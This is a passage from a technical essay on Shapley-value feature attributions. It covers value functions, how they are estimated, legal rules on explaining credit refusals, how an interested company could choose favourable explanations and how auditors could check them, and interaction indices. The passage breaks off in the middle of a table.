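The model with credits of −30 and 66 is contrived, but ordinary training produces milder versions of the problem. *Please Stop Permuting Features* (Hooker and Mentch, 2019) studies permutation importance, which shuffles a feature and so combines values from different cases, much as the interventional value function does. If a data set records sex and pregnancy, shuffling the pregnancy column tests the model on pregnant men as often as on pregnant women.

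In one simulation, the outcome was a weighted sum of ten features plus a little noise. The first five features had a weight of 1, and all ten had the same spread. When the features were independent, random forests, neural networks and linear regression all ranked them correctly. When the first two had a correlation of 0.9, the forests and networks ranked these two above the other three with the same weight, and often above a feature with a weight of 1.2. Linear regression still ranked them correctly. The distortion therefore requires both correlated features and a flexible model. As the sample grew, the distortion disappeared when correlations were weak, but when they were strong it only shrank and was still present with 5,000 cases.

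Hooker and Mentch showed why with a smaller simulation. They trained forests on 200 cases in which the outcome depended only on $x_1$, and an irrelevant feature, $x_2$, had a correlation of 0.9 with $x_1$. The cases lay along the diagonal of a square, where the forest's output depended almost only on $x_1$. The corner where $x_1$ is high and $x_2$ is low contained almost no cases. A tree predicts by averaging nearby training cases, so in this corner some trees used cases where both features were high, and others used cases where both were low. As a result, the forest's output there also depended on $x_2$. Shuffling $x_2$ moves many cases into such corners, which makes an irrelevant feature look important.

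The model is partly at fault here because it is wrong about the true function in the empty corners. But this error affects hardly any real predictions, so a user who wants to understand those predictions has little reason to care about it. Hooker and Mentch did not test Shapley values, but Kumar and colleagues extend the criticism to interventional Shapley values, because computing them also involves evaluating the model on recombined cases.

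Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026) repeat the criticism in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* and apply it to SHAP too. Their examples of impossible data are retired children and people who finished high school before they were born. One of their remedies predicts each feature from the others and shuffles only the prediction errors. They first transform every feature to a normal distribution, which keeps the shuffled values within the range of the data. If the transformed features are jointly normal, the new cases provably follow the same distribution as the real ones.

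This remedy measures only the information in a feature that the others don't contain. In the product example, any feature can be calculated from the other two, so nothing is left to shuffle and all three features score zero. Leave-one-out importance has the same problem with exact copies.

### Choosing a baseline

The baseline value function uses one reference input instead of random draws, but it still mixes values from two cases. In the product example, the baseline (0, 0, 0) satisfies the equation, but four of the six mixed inputs, such as (2, 3, 0), do not. All three models get the same credits as in the interventional column above.

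The choice of baseline also changes the Shapley values. For example, the model $x_1 x_2$ outputs 0 at each of three baselines that could all occur in the data, so the total to divide is always 6.

| Baseline | Credit of feature 1 | Credit of feature 2 | Credit of feature 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 0) | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| (2, 0, 0) | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| (0, 3, 0) | 6 | 0 | 0 |

A feature whose value equals its baseline always gets a Shapley value of zero, because adding it to a coalition changes nothing. With an all-black reference image, black pixels therefore get no credit, even if the model recognises an animal by its black fur. With an all-white reference, black pixels can get credit but white ones can't.

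Merrick and Taly (2019), in *The Explanation Game*, recommend making this dependence explicit. The analyst should first state a comparison, such as why a rejected loan application scored 0.28 compared with the accepted applications. The accepted applications then serve as the references, and the analyst examines how the attributions vary across them instead of reporting only an average. This clarifies what the attributions explain, but the mixed inputs may still be impossible, because one applicant's income may be incompatible with another's debt-to-income ratio.

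Integrated Gradients seems to avoid such mixtures because it follows a straight line from the baseline to the input. Sundararajan and Najmi explain how it relates to the Shapley value. In a box with the baseline at one corner and the input at the opposite corner, the baseline version of Shapley values moves along the edges, switching one whole feature at a time. If we split each feature's change into many small steps and treat each step as a player, a random order of steps stays close to the diagonal. As the steps get smaller, the Shapley values approach Integrated Gradients for smooth models. With a black reference image, Integrated Gradients runs the model on darker versions of the picture, while the baseline version uses pictures with some pixels blacked out.

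Darker pictures are more realistic, but the problem remains. In the product example, the point halfway between (0, 0, 0) and (2, 3, 6) is (1, 1.5, 3), where the third value should be 1.5. That violation of 1.5 is the largest on the line, compared with 6 at the mixed inputs. Even so, Integrated Gradients gives all three models the same credits as the baseline version, including −30, −30 and 66. A gradient measures the effect of changing one input while the others stay fixed, so even at a real case it depends on how the model behaves just outside the data.

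### Estimating conditional values

The conditional value function avoids impossible inputs by definition, but the analyst has to estimate up to $2^d$ conditional distributions for a model with $d$ features, or more than a million for 20 features.

The most direct estimate averages the model's output over all cases in the data that match the input on the present features. Sundararajan and Najmi show that this fails when every value of the input is unique in the data, as is common with precise measurements. Every non-empty coalition then matches only the input itself and is worth $f(x)$. The first feature added gets the whole difference between $f(x)$ and the average output, and the others get nothing. Averaging over all orders therefore gives every feature the same credit, regardless of the model. Their linear model of diabetes progression has a coefficient of 399 for body mass index and does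 not use sex, but adding a tiny amount of random noise to the data would give both features the same credit.

Such credits are wrong even by the conditional version's own standard. In *Error Analysis of Shapley Value-Based Model Explanations*, Zhao, Yu and colleagues (2024) consider the model $10x_2$ with two independent features, so the true conditional credit of $x_1$ is 0. But in a sample of 100 cases, only an outlier at (5, 1) has $x_1 = 5$, so the direct estimate for that case gives $x_1$ a credit of about 5, half of the predicted value of 10.

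An analyst can also average over cases that are similar rather than identical. Sundararajan and Najmi tried this on the diabetes data, counting values as equal if they differed by less than a tolerance of 0.1 or 0.2 standard deviations. They got different credits from the two tolerances and found it unclear how much smoothing to use. If the tolerance is so wide that all cases count as similar, the result is the interventional version. Zhao and colleagues describe the choice of tolerance as a trade-off between errors from sparse data and errors from simplifying assumptions.

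Another approach is to estimate $v(S)$ by regression, since $v(S)$ is the best prediction of the model's output from the features in $S$ under squared error. This can be done by fitting a separate regression for each coalition, or by training a single network on inputs with some features masked, as Frye and colleagues propose. Yeh, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations*, prove that a masked network with the lowest possible training error reproduces the direct estimate. If all values are unique, such a network would therefore again give every feature equal credit. Limiting the network's flexibility can prevent this, but a low training error is not evidence that the credits are right.

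Olsen, Glad and colleagues (2023) compared the main approaches in *A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values*. Methods that assume a particular distribution were the most accurate when the assumption was nearly correct. When the distribution is unknown, Olsen and colleagues recommend either a generative model, which learns to produce realistic values for the absent features, or a regression similar in form to the model being explained, such as a random forest to explain another random forest.

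Separate regressions were often accurate but slow to train. Olsen and Christensen (2026), in *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models*, speed them up with TabPFN, a neural network pretrained on more than 100 million synthetic data sets. TabPFN takes example cases as input and predicts new ones without retraining, so the same network can be used for every coalition. In simulations with eight normally distributed features and correlations of 0.5 or 0.9 between neighbouring features, only methods that assumed a normal or nearly normal distribution did better than TabPFN.

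The true worth of each coalition is unknown on real data, so Olsen and Christensen measured the average squared difference between the model's prediction and each coalition's estimated worth, where a lower score is better.

| Data set | Features | Model explained | Assuming independence | Best earlier method | Best TabPFN version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abalone, continuous features | 7 | Smooth | 8.679 | 1.169 | 1.135 |
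| Abalone, all features | 8 | Smooth | 9.144 | 1.180 | 1.142 |
| Diabetes | 10 | Smooth | 0.196 | 0.126 | 0.125 |
| Wine | 11 | Random forest | 0.145 | 0.071 | 0.129 |
| Adult (census) | 14 | Boosted trees | 0.041 | 0.026 | 0.029 |

Assuming that features are independent is a poor approximation when they are strongly correlated, as in the abalone data, where the average correlation is 0.89. TabPFN is slightly better than the best earlier method on the first three data sets and much faster than some of its competitors. On the full abalone data, it took about 4 minutes, compared with 12 hours for the runner-up, but TabPFN ran on a graphics processor and the runner-up didn't.

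The paper describes TabPFN as only marginally worse on such models, which understates the gap in the wine result. TabPFN's score of 0.129 is closer to the score from assuming independent features than to the 0.071 from separate random forests, and some versions of TabPFN scored 0.145, no better than assuming independence. Even exact worths would not score 0, because a few features rarely determine a prediction completely. But the forests' result shows that the minimum is no higher than about 0.071, so at least 0.058 of TabPFN's score is estimation error.

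Good estimates are therefore feasible for about a dozen features, especially if the model is smooth. With more features, computing time soon becomes a problem. Olsen and Christensen report that explaining 162 predictions for the census data, with 16,384 coalitions, took three days of computing with TabPFN and 35 days with the slower alternative.

### Discounting unlikely inputs

Two proposals still fill in absent features interventionally but limit the influence of unlikely inputs. Yeh and colleagues motivate theirs by arguing that conditional values also depend on how a model behaves where data are scarce. If someone has a very unusual value for one feature, all the cases that share that value are unusual too, and the worth of the feature depends entirely on those cases. This is consistent with the guarantee from Frye and colleagues, which covers models that agree on every input that can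 occur, including rare ones.

Yeh and colleagues tested this effect by retraining a census network to reverse the influence of sex at inputs unlike the data, while keeping more than 99% of test predictions the same. Someone who wanted to hide a bias could do the same. The credit given to sex became negative under the baseline and interventional versions, and fell by more than half under two estimates of the conditional version. For one of these estimates, however, they had altered the masked network that produced it, so that result shows a weakness of the estimator rather than of conditional values themselves.

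Their alternative, Joint Baseline Shapley or JBshap, multiplies the model's output by the probability density $p$ of the input:

$$v(S) = f(x_S, b_{\bar S})\; p(x_S, b_{\bar S})$$

Mixed inputs that hardly ever occur now have little weight, and in the census test the credit given to sex fell only slightly. Yeh and colleagues prove that this is the only value function that satisfies their axioms, which include robustness to changes in low-density regions. The credits still satisfy the efficiency axiom for the game, but they add up to $f(x)p(x) - f(b)p(b)$ instead of $f(x) - f(b)$, so they no longer divide up the prediction.

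Taufiq, Blöbaum and Minorics (2023), in *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values*, show how far this can go wrong. Take two independent standard normal features and the model $f = e^{x_1^2/2}$, which ignores $x_2$. Multiplying by the density cancels the dependence on $x_1$:

$$f(x)\,p(x) = e^{x_1^2/2} \cdot \frac{1}{2\pi}\, e^{-(x_1^2 + x_2^2)/2} = \frac{1}{2\pi}\, e^{-x_2^2/2}$$

The model's output rises from 1 at the baseline (0, 0) to 1.65 at the input (1, 1). JBshap gives $x_1$, the only feature the model uses, a credit of 0 and gives $x_2$ a credit of −0.06, so the total credit is negative even though the output increases.

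Taufiq and colleagues propose ManifoldShap, which uses the density only to decide which inputs to discard. The analyst chooses a region $Z$ that contains most of the data, and the method averages over the filled-in inputs that fall inside it:

$$v(S) = E\big[ f(X) \mid do(X_S = x_S),\; X \in Z \big]$$

If two models differ by at most $\delta$ within $Z$, the worth of every coalition differs by at most $\delta$. In the product example, let $Z$ contain all inputs whose third value is within 0.01 of the product of the first two. The models $x_3$ and $11x_3 - 10x_1x_2$ then differ by less than 0.1 inside $Z$, so the method's credits for them differ by less than 0.2, whereas their interventional credits for feature 3 differ by 60. But the method has to discard nearly all of its draws. With $x_1 = 2$ and $x_2 = 3$, only about 8 in a million random values of $X_3$ are within 0.01 of 6.

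ManifoldShap credits add up to the difference between the prediction and the average prediction within $Z$, but the method does not guarantee zero credit for unused features. In the earlier example, where two inputs are always equal and the model returns the first, restricting the inputs to possible ones leaves only one way to fill in the absent feature. The unused feature then gets a credit of 1/4 when both inputs are 1, as it does under the conditional version.

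The violation is usually smaller when the correlation is imperfect. Taufiq and colleagues simulated two features with a correlation of 0.85 and a model that returned the first. Across 500 cases, the unused second feature never got more credit than the first under the interventional version, but it did in 4% of cases with ManifoldShap, about 20% with a random-baseline form of JBshap, and more than 30% with the conditional version. They then made the model depend strongly on the second feature, but only outside a region that held 99.9% of the data. The second feature ranked first in more than half of the cases under the interventional version and in about 10% under ManifoldShap, the lowest share of any method tested.

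## Explanations supplied by an interested party

An analyst who computes attributions for their own use can choose the value function that suits their question. A lender or insurer that has to explain a refusal also chooses the value function, but the explanation goes to someone who may want to contest the decision. An explanation that reveals a mistake or discrimination could lead to a complaint or a lawsuit, so the company has a reason to prefer some explanations over others.

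### What the law requires

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act entitles applicants who are refused credit to the specific reasons for the refusal. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *Comment for 1002.9* is the official interpretation of the rule that implements this right. The lender must give reasons that describe factors it actually considered or scored, and it may not leave out any principal reason. It doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so "length of residence" is enough. The Bureau sets no number of reasons but thinks more than four are unlikely to help.

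The Bureau also accepts several ways of selecting the reasons when a lender uses a credit scoring system. One compares the applicant's points for each factor with the average among people who barely passed, and another compares them with the average among all applicants. In both, the factors with the largest shortfalls become the reasons. If the score is a sum of points, each shortfall is the factor's interventional Shapley value with the sign reversed. The two methods then differ only in the reference data, meaning the cases that supply the values of absent features.

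Suppose the pass mark is 70 and an applicant scores 55.

| Factor | Applicant | Average of those who just passed | Shortfall | Average of all applicants | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 20 | 30 | 10 | 23 | 3 |
| Length of residence | 10 | 14 | 4 | 19 | 9 |
| Existing debts | 25 | 28 | 3 | 32 | 7 |
| Total | 55 | 72 | 17 | 74 | 19 |

Income is the most important reason under the first method and the least important under the second. Both calculations are correct, and the lender may use either.

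The rule limits the choice of value function more tightly. Conditional Shapley values can give credit to a feature that the model doesn't use, so a lender that based its reasons on them might name a factor that its system didn't score.

The main European Union ruling is the Court of Justice's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (27 February 2025). A mobile phone company had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet found her not creditworthy. The agency told her that it had given certain sociodemographic data equal weight, and it sent her a score that contradicted the refusal by suggesting very good credit standing.

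The Court ruled that the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step satisfies this right, because an ordinary person could not readily understand them. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell the applicant how much the result would have changed if their personal data had been different. A company that wants to protect a trade secret must show the information to the supervisory authority or a court, which decides how much the applicant may see.

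Article 86 of the EU's AI Act, *Right to explanation of individual decision-making*, also lets people ask an organisation that used a high-risk AI system for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The leasing industry association Leaseurope points out that high-risk systems include those that assess creditworthiness. The European consumer organisation BEUC argues in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that the explanations must enable people to challenge decisions effectively.

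It is unclear whether a refused borrower can rely on this right before 2 December 2027. In July 2026 the EU postponed parts of the Act through Regulation (EU) 2026/1744. The general starting date remained 2 August 2026, as the law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte explains in *Digital Omnibus AI*, and Article 86 was not postponed. But Article 86 covers only high-risk systems, and under the amended *Article 113*, the rules that classify credit scoring systems as high-risk apply only from 2 December 2027.

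### SHAP among insurance regulators

None of these texts prescribes SHAP, but US insurance regulators have been discussing what it can do. In February 2026, Raymond Sheh of Johns Hopkins University gave a talk, *Shapley Values and the Reason for Explanation* (Sheh, 2026), to a book club of the National Association of Insurance Commissioners, which brings together state regulators. Sheh spoke in a personal capacity, so the talk does not represent the association's policy.

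Sheh called SHAP a "post-hoc rationalization", an account that fits the model's observed behaviour but is not meant to show how the model reached its output. Sheh also warned in the talk that SHAP may run a model on impossible inputs, such as one-year-olds who are six feet tall. Sheh suggested that regulators first decide what they need an explanation for and then check whether SHAP can provide it. In some cases, an insurer may be able to use a model that is simple enough to understand directly.

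"Rationalization" is perhaps too harsh a word for a calculation that others can repeat. The model, the input, the players, the value function and the reference data together determine the Shapley values, apart from sampling error. An insurer that wants a convenient answer therefore has to choose these to produce it.

### When several explanations are defensible

*Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) argues that this freedom defeats the purpose of explaining a refusal. Applicants want explanations so that they can contest a decision or do better next time, and only a correct explanation helps with either. But Bordt and colleagues think a complicated model's decision has no single true reason. Each explanation method highlights a different property of the model, and nothing in the model determines which property matters.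 The company can therefore pick the explanation that is hardest to contest, and the applicant can't show that another would have been more correct.

A company might give honest explanations to keep people's trust. This can work when two parties deal with each other repeatedly and can check what they are told. But a refused applicant often gets one explanation and has no way to test it.

Researchers have built models that base decisions on a protected attribute without their SHAP explanations showing it. Bordt and colleagues argue that a company doesn't need to build such a model, because ordinary technical choices already give it enough freedom to shape its explanations. For one person in a set of census data, SHAP gave a large share of the credit to age, while another method, DiCE, gave the most to capital gains. On data about diabetes patients, a linear regression and a random forest agreed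 on 94% of predictions, but their SHAP explanations could differ even where the predictions agreed. These examples concern individual cases, so they don't show how often a company could change the main reason for a refusal.

The party explaining a decision has similar freedom to choose when it tells applicants what would have changed the result, as the Court of Justice suggested. On a German credit data set, Bordt and colleagues found more than 100 such explanations for each person. For a typical person, fewer than half of the changes that would have reversed one model's decision would also have reversed the same decision by a second model.

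With Shapley values, the explainer has to make at least four choices:

- Reference data: Bordt and colleagues constructed an example with two population groups and explained one person's result twice. When they used only the person's own group as reference data, nearly all the credit went to one feature. When they used both groups, it went to the other.
- Value function: the conditional version can reveal that postcode stands in for ethnicity, which the interventional version can't.
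- Grouping: suppose income has a credit of −0.30 and debts have −0.20. If the company instead lists salary, bonus and rental income separately, at −0.10 each, debts become the top reason.
- Coding: the same age can enter the calculation as a number or as a range, such as 30 to 39.

The company also chooses the model, and equally accurate models, even ones that agree on every real case, can have different attributions.

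Still, the argument that no explanation is correct depends on the question being vague. "Why was I refused?" has many answers, but in a simple points system, "Which factors put me furthest below the people who just passed?" has only one. A regulator could require companies to answer the second question. Bordt and colleagues accept that different methods measure different things, but they object that the company decides which of these things the applicant hears about.

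Some explanations are also false. An auditor can reject an explanation that names a factor the model doesn't use, or one that contradicts the decision, as in the Austrian case, without first deciding which explanation would be best.

### How much the coding of features matters

Analysts often sort a feature into ranges or merge small categories for reasons unrelated to explanations. Hwang, Bell and colleagues (2025), in *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation*, measured how this affects SHAP values. They used census data on 46,144 people in Virginia and trained boosted trees to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000. They then sorted age into different numbers of ranges and trained a new model each time.

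With fewer ranges, age received less credit on average. For some people, its rank changed by as many as 20 positions, and where age had been the top feature, it often fell by three to five. The data set has only eight features, so a 20-position shift is possible only because each category of a feature such as occupation became a separate column with its own rank. Such columns also duplicate each other, so a non-smoker can get credit once because "smoker: no" is true and again because "smoker: yes" is false.

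Part of the change is legitimate. A model given only broad age ranges has less information about age and may rely on it less, in which case age should get less credit. In one example, however, Hwang and colleagues kept the model fixed and changed only how they coded age for the explanation. For one person, the weight of age fell from 0.99 to 0.37 and its rank from first to fifth.

In *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, Patel (2026) ran a larger test with a fixed model, a random forest trained on a different set of census data. Patel replaced each person's age with the midpoint of their age range and compared the SHAP values for 120 people before and after. In the table, a change in age's credit counts as large if it exceeds 95% of the changes that come from rerunning SHAP on the same data. Credits are in percentage points of predicted probability.

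| Coding of age | Median change in age's credit | Large change in credit, same decision | Decision changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 ranges of equal width | 2.15 | 94% of people | 5.8% |
| 5 ranges of equal width | 0.33 | 73% | 1.7% |
| 10 ranges of equal width | 0.12 | 52% | 0.8% |
| 3 ranges with equal numbers of people | 0.62 | 90% | 1.7% |
| 5 ranges with equal numbers of people | 0.36 | 85% | 3.3% |
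| 10 ranges with equal numbers of people | 0.09 | 45% | 0.8% |

"Large" here is relative to how much the results changed when SHAP was rerun, which was very little. In the last row, 45% of people had a large change, but the median change was less than a tenth of a percentage point. The coarsest coding had a larger effect, about 5% of the total credit given to all features.

The rankings hardly changed, and for the typical person the three most important features were the same under every coding. A US refusal notice can list factors without amounts, so this kind of recoding would usually leave it unchanged, though it might change a statement about how much age counted. Patel treated each original feature as one player, however many categories it had, which may be one reason the rankings were steadier than in the Virginia data.

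Patel also proves that recoding age in this way gives the same SHAP values as leaving the model unchanged and rounding the ages of both the person and the reference cases. With three ranges of equal width, everyone younger than about 41 was treated as 29.2 years old. So a 40-year-old would receive a correct explanation of the prediction for a 29-year-old. The error comes from the game the analyst set up, and an auditor can detect it by checking whether the explained input is the one the model used for the decision.

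### Safeguards

One safeguard is to fix the method before the company knows which refusals it will have to explain. A regulator could prescribe the reference data, value function, grouping and coding, or the company could register its choices in advance. Either would stop the company from switching methods between applicants. But the company could still register the method that suits it best overall, or choose whichever of several equally accurate models gives the explanations it prefers under that method. Bordt and colleagues doubt that an auditor could successfully object to the choice of model, because many architectures and settings are reasonable.

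If an auditor chooses the reference data, the company can't select a comparison that favours it. To learn why people narrowly failed, for instance, the auditor could compare them with those who narrowly passed. The auditor would need permission to run the company's model on inputs the auditor chooses. Bordt and colleagues argue that an auditor with such access no longer needs the company's explanations and should test the decisions directly. They concede that some of these tests may resemble explanation methods, but consider it essential that the auditor designs and runs them. On that view, an auditor could still use Shapley values if the auditor calculated them.

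With access to the code and training data, an auditor can check whether the software does what the company claims, retrain the model with other settings and calculate alternative explanations. These checks still don't identify one correct explanation, and examining a system built by a large team may take more staff and money than the auditor has.

The Dun & Bradstreet ruling should make such checks easier in the EU, because a company can't use trade secrecy to keep the relevant information from the authority or court. An expert appointed by the Austrian court had proposed that the agency disclose the scores it calculated with the same rule during the six months before and after the woman's score, so that someone could test its explanation against many decisions instead of one. Because this disclosure may contain other people's personal data, the Court of Justice of the European Union left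 it to the authority or court to decide how much the woman could see.

Auditors can also compare outcomes across groups, which requires no attribution. They need to know each applicant's group, but they don't have to rely on the company's account of its model. A common test is the four-fifths rule, which flags a group if its approval rate is less than 80% of the highest group's rate.

Ferrara objects to such fixed thresholds because they ignore the size of the groups. Suppose a lender approves 7 of 20 applicants in one group and 10 of 20 in another. The first group's rate is 70% of the second's, so the rule flags it. But even if both groups had the same underlying approval rate, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 40% of the time. With 10,000 applicants in each group and approval rates of 45% and 50%, the rule flags nothing, although chance would be very unlikely to produce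 that gap. Ferrara therefore proposes statistical tests that adapt to group size, and accepts that some groups are too small to draw any conclusion.

A real gap may also reflect a legitimate factor such as income. For rankings of applicants, Ferrara removes the part of the ranking that the relevant features can explain and tests whether the rest still depends on group membership. The auditor needs the applicants' data and the final ranking, but not access to the model. Someone still has to decide which features count as legitimate. Tests of outcomes can reveal discrimination against a group, but they can't show why the lender refused a particular applicant.

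### Attributions for an honest developer

Bordt and colleagues limit their criticism to situations where the parties' interests conflict. They think attributions can help when everyone involved wants the same thing, as when a developer looks for faults in a model, a scientist explores data, or a company builds a diagnostic tool with the doctors who will use it. In these settings, the freedom to choose a method is an advantage. If two versions of SHAP disagree, the developer can look for the reason and has nothing to gain from hiding either result.

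An attribution that makes no sense can be especially useful because, as Sheh points out, it may be a good explanation of a bad model, such as one that relies on the wrong feature of a correlated pair. Ferrara's test for group differences in Shapley values also suits a developer better than an outside auditor, who would have to trust the company's calculation if it supplied the attributions. A developer can follow up a suspicious result by removing the feature, retraining the model and checking which predictions change.

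## Outputs that depend on combinations of features

When a model's output depends on a combination of features, a Shapley attribution can hide how the model works, because it has only one number per feature to describe that combination. Even an honest developer with full access to the model can get such an attribution. This happens even when the features are independent, so that the conditional and interventional value functions agree and no feature duplicates another.

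### Equal credit for unequal values

Kumar and colleagues consider the model $f = x_1 x_2 \cdots x_d$, where the features are independent and each averages 0. If any feature is absent, the expected product is 0, so every coalition except the full one is worth 0. The only non-zero dividend is $f(x)$, which belongs to all $d$ features together. The Shapley value splits it equally, so each feature gets $f(x)/d$, whatever its own value.

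For the input (10, 0.5, 0.2), the output is 1 and each feature gets a credit of 1/3. Raising the last feature by 0.1 increases the output to 1.5, while raising the first by 0.1 increases it only to 1.01. The equal credits don't show which change would matter most, but they are consistent with the fact that resetting any one of the three features to its average brings the output to 0.

The tie depends on the averages being 0. If two independent features average 1 instead, each has some effect of its own. For $f = x_1 x_2$ at (3, 2), the credits are then 3 and 2.

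The exclusive-or function returns 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. Suppose both inputs are fair coins, and we want to explain the output of 0 at (1, 1). The expected output is 1/2 whether we know neither coin or only one, so neither feature has any effect of its own. When we know both, the expected output drops to 0. The pair's dividend is −1/2, so each feature gets −1/4. At (1, 0) the output is 1, and each feature gets +1/4. The first feature is 1 in both cases, so its credit changes sign only because the second feature changes. The average output when the first feature is 1 is 1/2, the same as the average over all cases, but a user might read −1/4 as evidence that a value of 1 lowers the output.

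As in the games with keys, both results follow from symmetry and efficiency alone, so any rule that assigns each feature one number and satisfies these two axioms gives the same results.

### What additivity adds

The additivity axiom matters when a model mixes separate and joint effects. *Shapley Residuals* (Kumar, Scheidegger and colleagues, 2021) compares $x_1 + x_2 + x_3$ with $x_1 + 2x_2x_3$ at the input (1, 1, 1), where the features are again independent with averages of 0. Both models output 3, and every feature gets a credit of 1 in both. But raising $x_2$ by 0.1 adds 0.1 to the first output and 0.2 to the second.

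In the second model, symmetry requires equal credit for $x_2$ and $x_3$, and efficiency requires a total of 3. Credits of 2, 1/2 and 1/2 would also meet both conditions. Additivity rules them out because it requires each feature's credit to be the sum of its credits in two separate games, $x_1$ and $2x_2x_3$.

Theorists find additivity the hardest axiom to defend because the sum of two games often has no clear meaning, so it is hard to see why fairness in the sum should follow from fairness in the parts. Osborne and Rubinstein's 1994 textbook, which Kumar and colleagues quote, calls it "mathematically convenient" and "not nearly so innocent as the other two" axioms.

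Many other rules satisfy efficiency, symmetry and the dummy axiom but not additivity. One gives nothing to features that never contribute and divides the total equally among the rest. For $3x_1 + x_2$ at (1, 1), it gives each feature 2, while the Shapley value gives 3 and 1. The Shapley value's credits are therefore sensible in a linear model because of additivity. Kumar and colleagues argue that for someone who wants to know which change of input would change the output most, Shapley values are as uninformative about non-additive models as this rule is about linear ones. This is fair for the pure product, but too harsh for a model in which interactions are a small correction to separate effects.

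Shapley values also describe many nonlinear additive models well. A generalized additive model is a sum of functions of single features, such as $x_1^2 + \sin x_2$. Bordt and von Luxburg (2022), in *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back*, prove that interventional Shapley values recover each of these functions, up to a constant, even if the features are correlated. When they fitted such a model to travel survey data, the Kernel SHAP values for one feature lay almost exactly on the model's curve for that feature.

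*Uniqueness of the Shapley Value* (Neyman, 1989) partly answers the complaint that additivity compares unrelated games. It proves that the axioms need to hold only for subgames of the game in question (the same game with some players shut out) and for sums and differences of those subgames. An analyst can therefore justify the credits for one model without saying anything about other models, but still has to accept that credits add up across these artificial combinations.

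### Young's route to the same rule

Another way to answer the complaint is to derive the Shapley value without additivity. *Axiomatizing the Shapley Value Without Linearity* (Young, 1982) replaces additivity and the dummy axiom with strong monotonicity, which requires that a player's credit not fall when the player's marginal contributions rise or stay the same. Young proves that the Shapley value is the only rule that satisfies strong monotonicity, symmetry and efficiency. Lundberg and Lee used the 1985 version of this theorem to justify SHAP.

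The equal-division rule above shows why one might want strong monotonicity. If the model changes from $3x_1 + x_2$ to $3x_1 + 5x_2$, the rule raises the credit of $x_1$ from 2 to 4, although $x_1$ contributes the same amount as before.

Young's working paper covers games in which separate coalitions never lose by merging. Without that restriction, the proof is shorter:

1. If a player has the same marginal contributions in two games, monotonicity applies in both directions, so the player's credit is the same in both.
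2. If every coalition is worth 0, symmetry and efficiency give everyone 0. By step 1, a player who never adds anything therefore gets 0 in any game.
3. Take a game with several non-zero dividends, and assume that the result holds for games with fewer. Remove the dividend of a group that does not include player $i$. This leaves $i$'s marginal contributions unchanged, so $i$ gets the same credit as in the simpler game, which is the Shapley value.
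4. Step 3 settles the credit of every player who is missing from at least one of the groups. Any remaining players belong to all of the groups, which makes them interchangeable, so they share what is left equally.

Young's theorem gives the rule a less arbitrary foundation but does not change any credits. Young points out that linearity, which includes additivity, follows from the new conditions, so anyone who rejects additivity must also reject one of them. The exclusive-or features still get −1/4 each, because Young keeps symmetry and efficiency. Monotonicity also concerns marginal contributions in the game, which can be a poor guide to the effect of changing a feature in the model. The credits are therefore no more informative about interactions than before, and describing interactions requires separate numbers for groups of features.

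### Scores for pairs

For two features, the obvious score is the pair's dividend:

$$v(\{1,2\}) - v(\{1\}) - v(\{2\}) + v(\varnothing)$$

It is 0 for the fruit pickers, +1 for the two different keys and −1 for the two copies of one key, so it distinguishes three games that have the same Shapley values.

The sign of an interaction between features has to be read alongside their separate effects. Exclusive-or at (1, 1) has an interaction of −1/2, but its features are not redundant, since neither contributes anything alone. Redundancy appears as an interaction with the opposite sign to the separate effects. Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal (2019), in *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index*, found this pattern in most of the influential pairs in a random forest that predicts house prices. They think correlation between the features is the reason.

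The same pattern can also have a linguistic cause. *Faith-Shap* (Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar, 2022) explains a language model's classification of a film review as positive. The review contained the words "never forgot". Each word had a negative score, but their interaction was +0.818. An attribution with one number per word would have to include this interaction in the scores of "never" and "forgot".

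An interaction score still depends on the value function. Take the additive model $x_1 + 3x_2$ at (1, 1), where both features have mean 0, variance 1 and a correlation of 0.5. Under the interventional version, the interaction is 0. Under the conditional version, the value is 2.5 for the first feature alone, 3.5 for the second alone and 4 for the pair, so the interaction is −2. This score comes from the overlap between the features in the data, since the model has no interaction. The conditional version can also give interaction scores to features that the model ignores, as *Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition* (2024) points out for one of the indices below.

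### Why the indices disagree

With three or more players, a pair's interaction can depend on who else is present. In a majority vote among three players, a coalition is worth 1 if it has at least two members and 0 otherwise. The interaction between players 1 and 2 is +1 when player 3 is absent, because both are needed for a majority, and −1 when player 3 is present, because either one is enough. There are several ways to combine these values into a single interaction index.

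The Shapley interaction index, which Michel Grabisch and Marc Roubens developed in 1999, averages a pair's interaction over random orders in which the two players arrive together. Single players keep their ordinary Shapley values, which already add up to the total, so including the pair scores as well usually makes the sum too high or too low.

Bordt and von Luxburg correct this with $n$-Shapley values, which give scores to groups of up to $n$ features. For $n = 2$, each pair's score is its Shapley interaction index, and each single feature's score is its Shapley value minus half the index of every pair that contains it. For larger $n$, a similar correction applies at every step, and at $n = d$ each group's score is its dividend.

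Dhamdhere and colleagues' Shapley–Taylor index gives each single feature only the value it has alone. For each pair, it measures the interaction when only the features ahead of both in a random order are present, and averages the result over random orders. Shapley values are the best additive approximation to the game under the weighted regression that Kernel SHAP uses. Faith-Shap, proposed by Tsai and colleagues, adds a term for each pair to this regression.

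The table gives the results of these methods for the majority vote and for a model with three features that can be present or absent. In the second model, each feature present adds 1 to the output, and all three together add a further 6, for a total of 9.

| Method, up to pairs | Three-way bonus: each feature | Three-way bonus: each pair | Sum | Majority: each player | Majority: each pair | Sum |
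|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | 3 | – | 9 | 1/3 | – | 1 |
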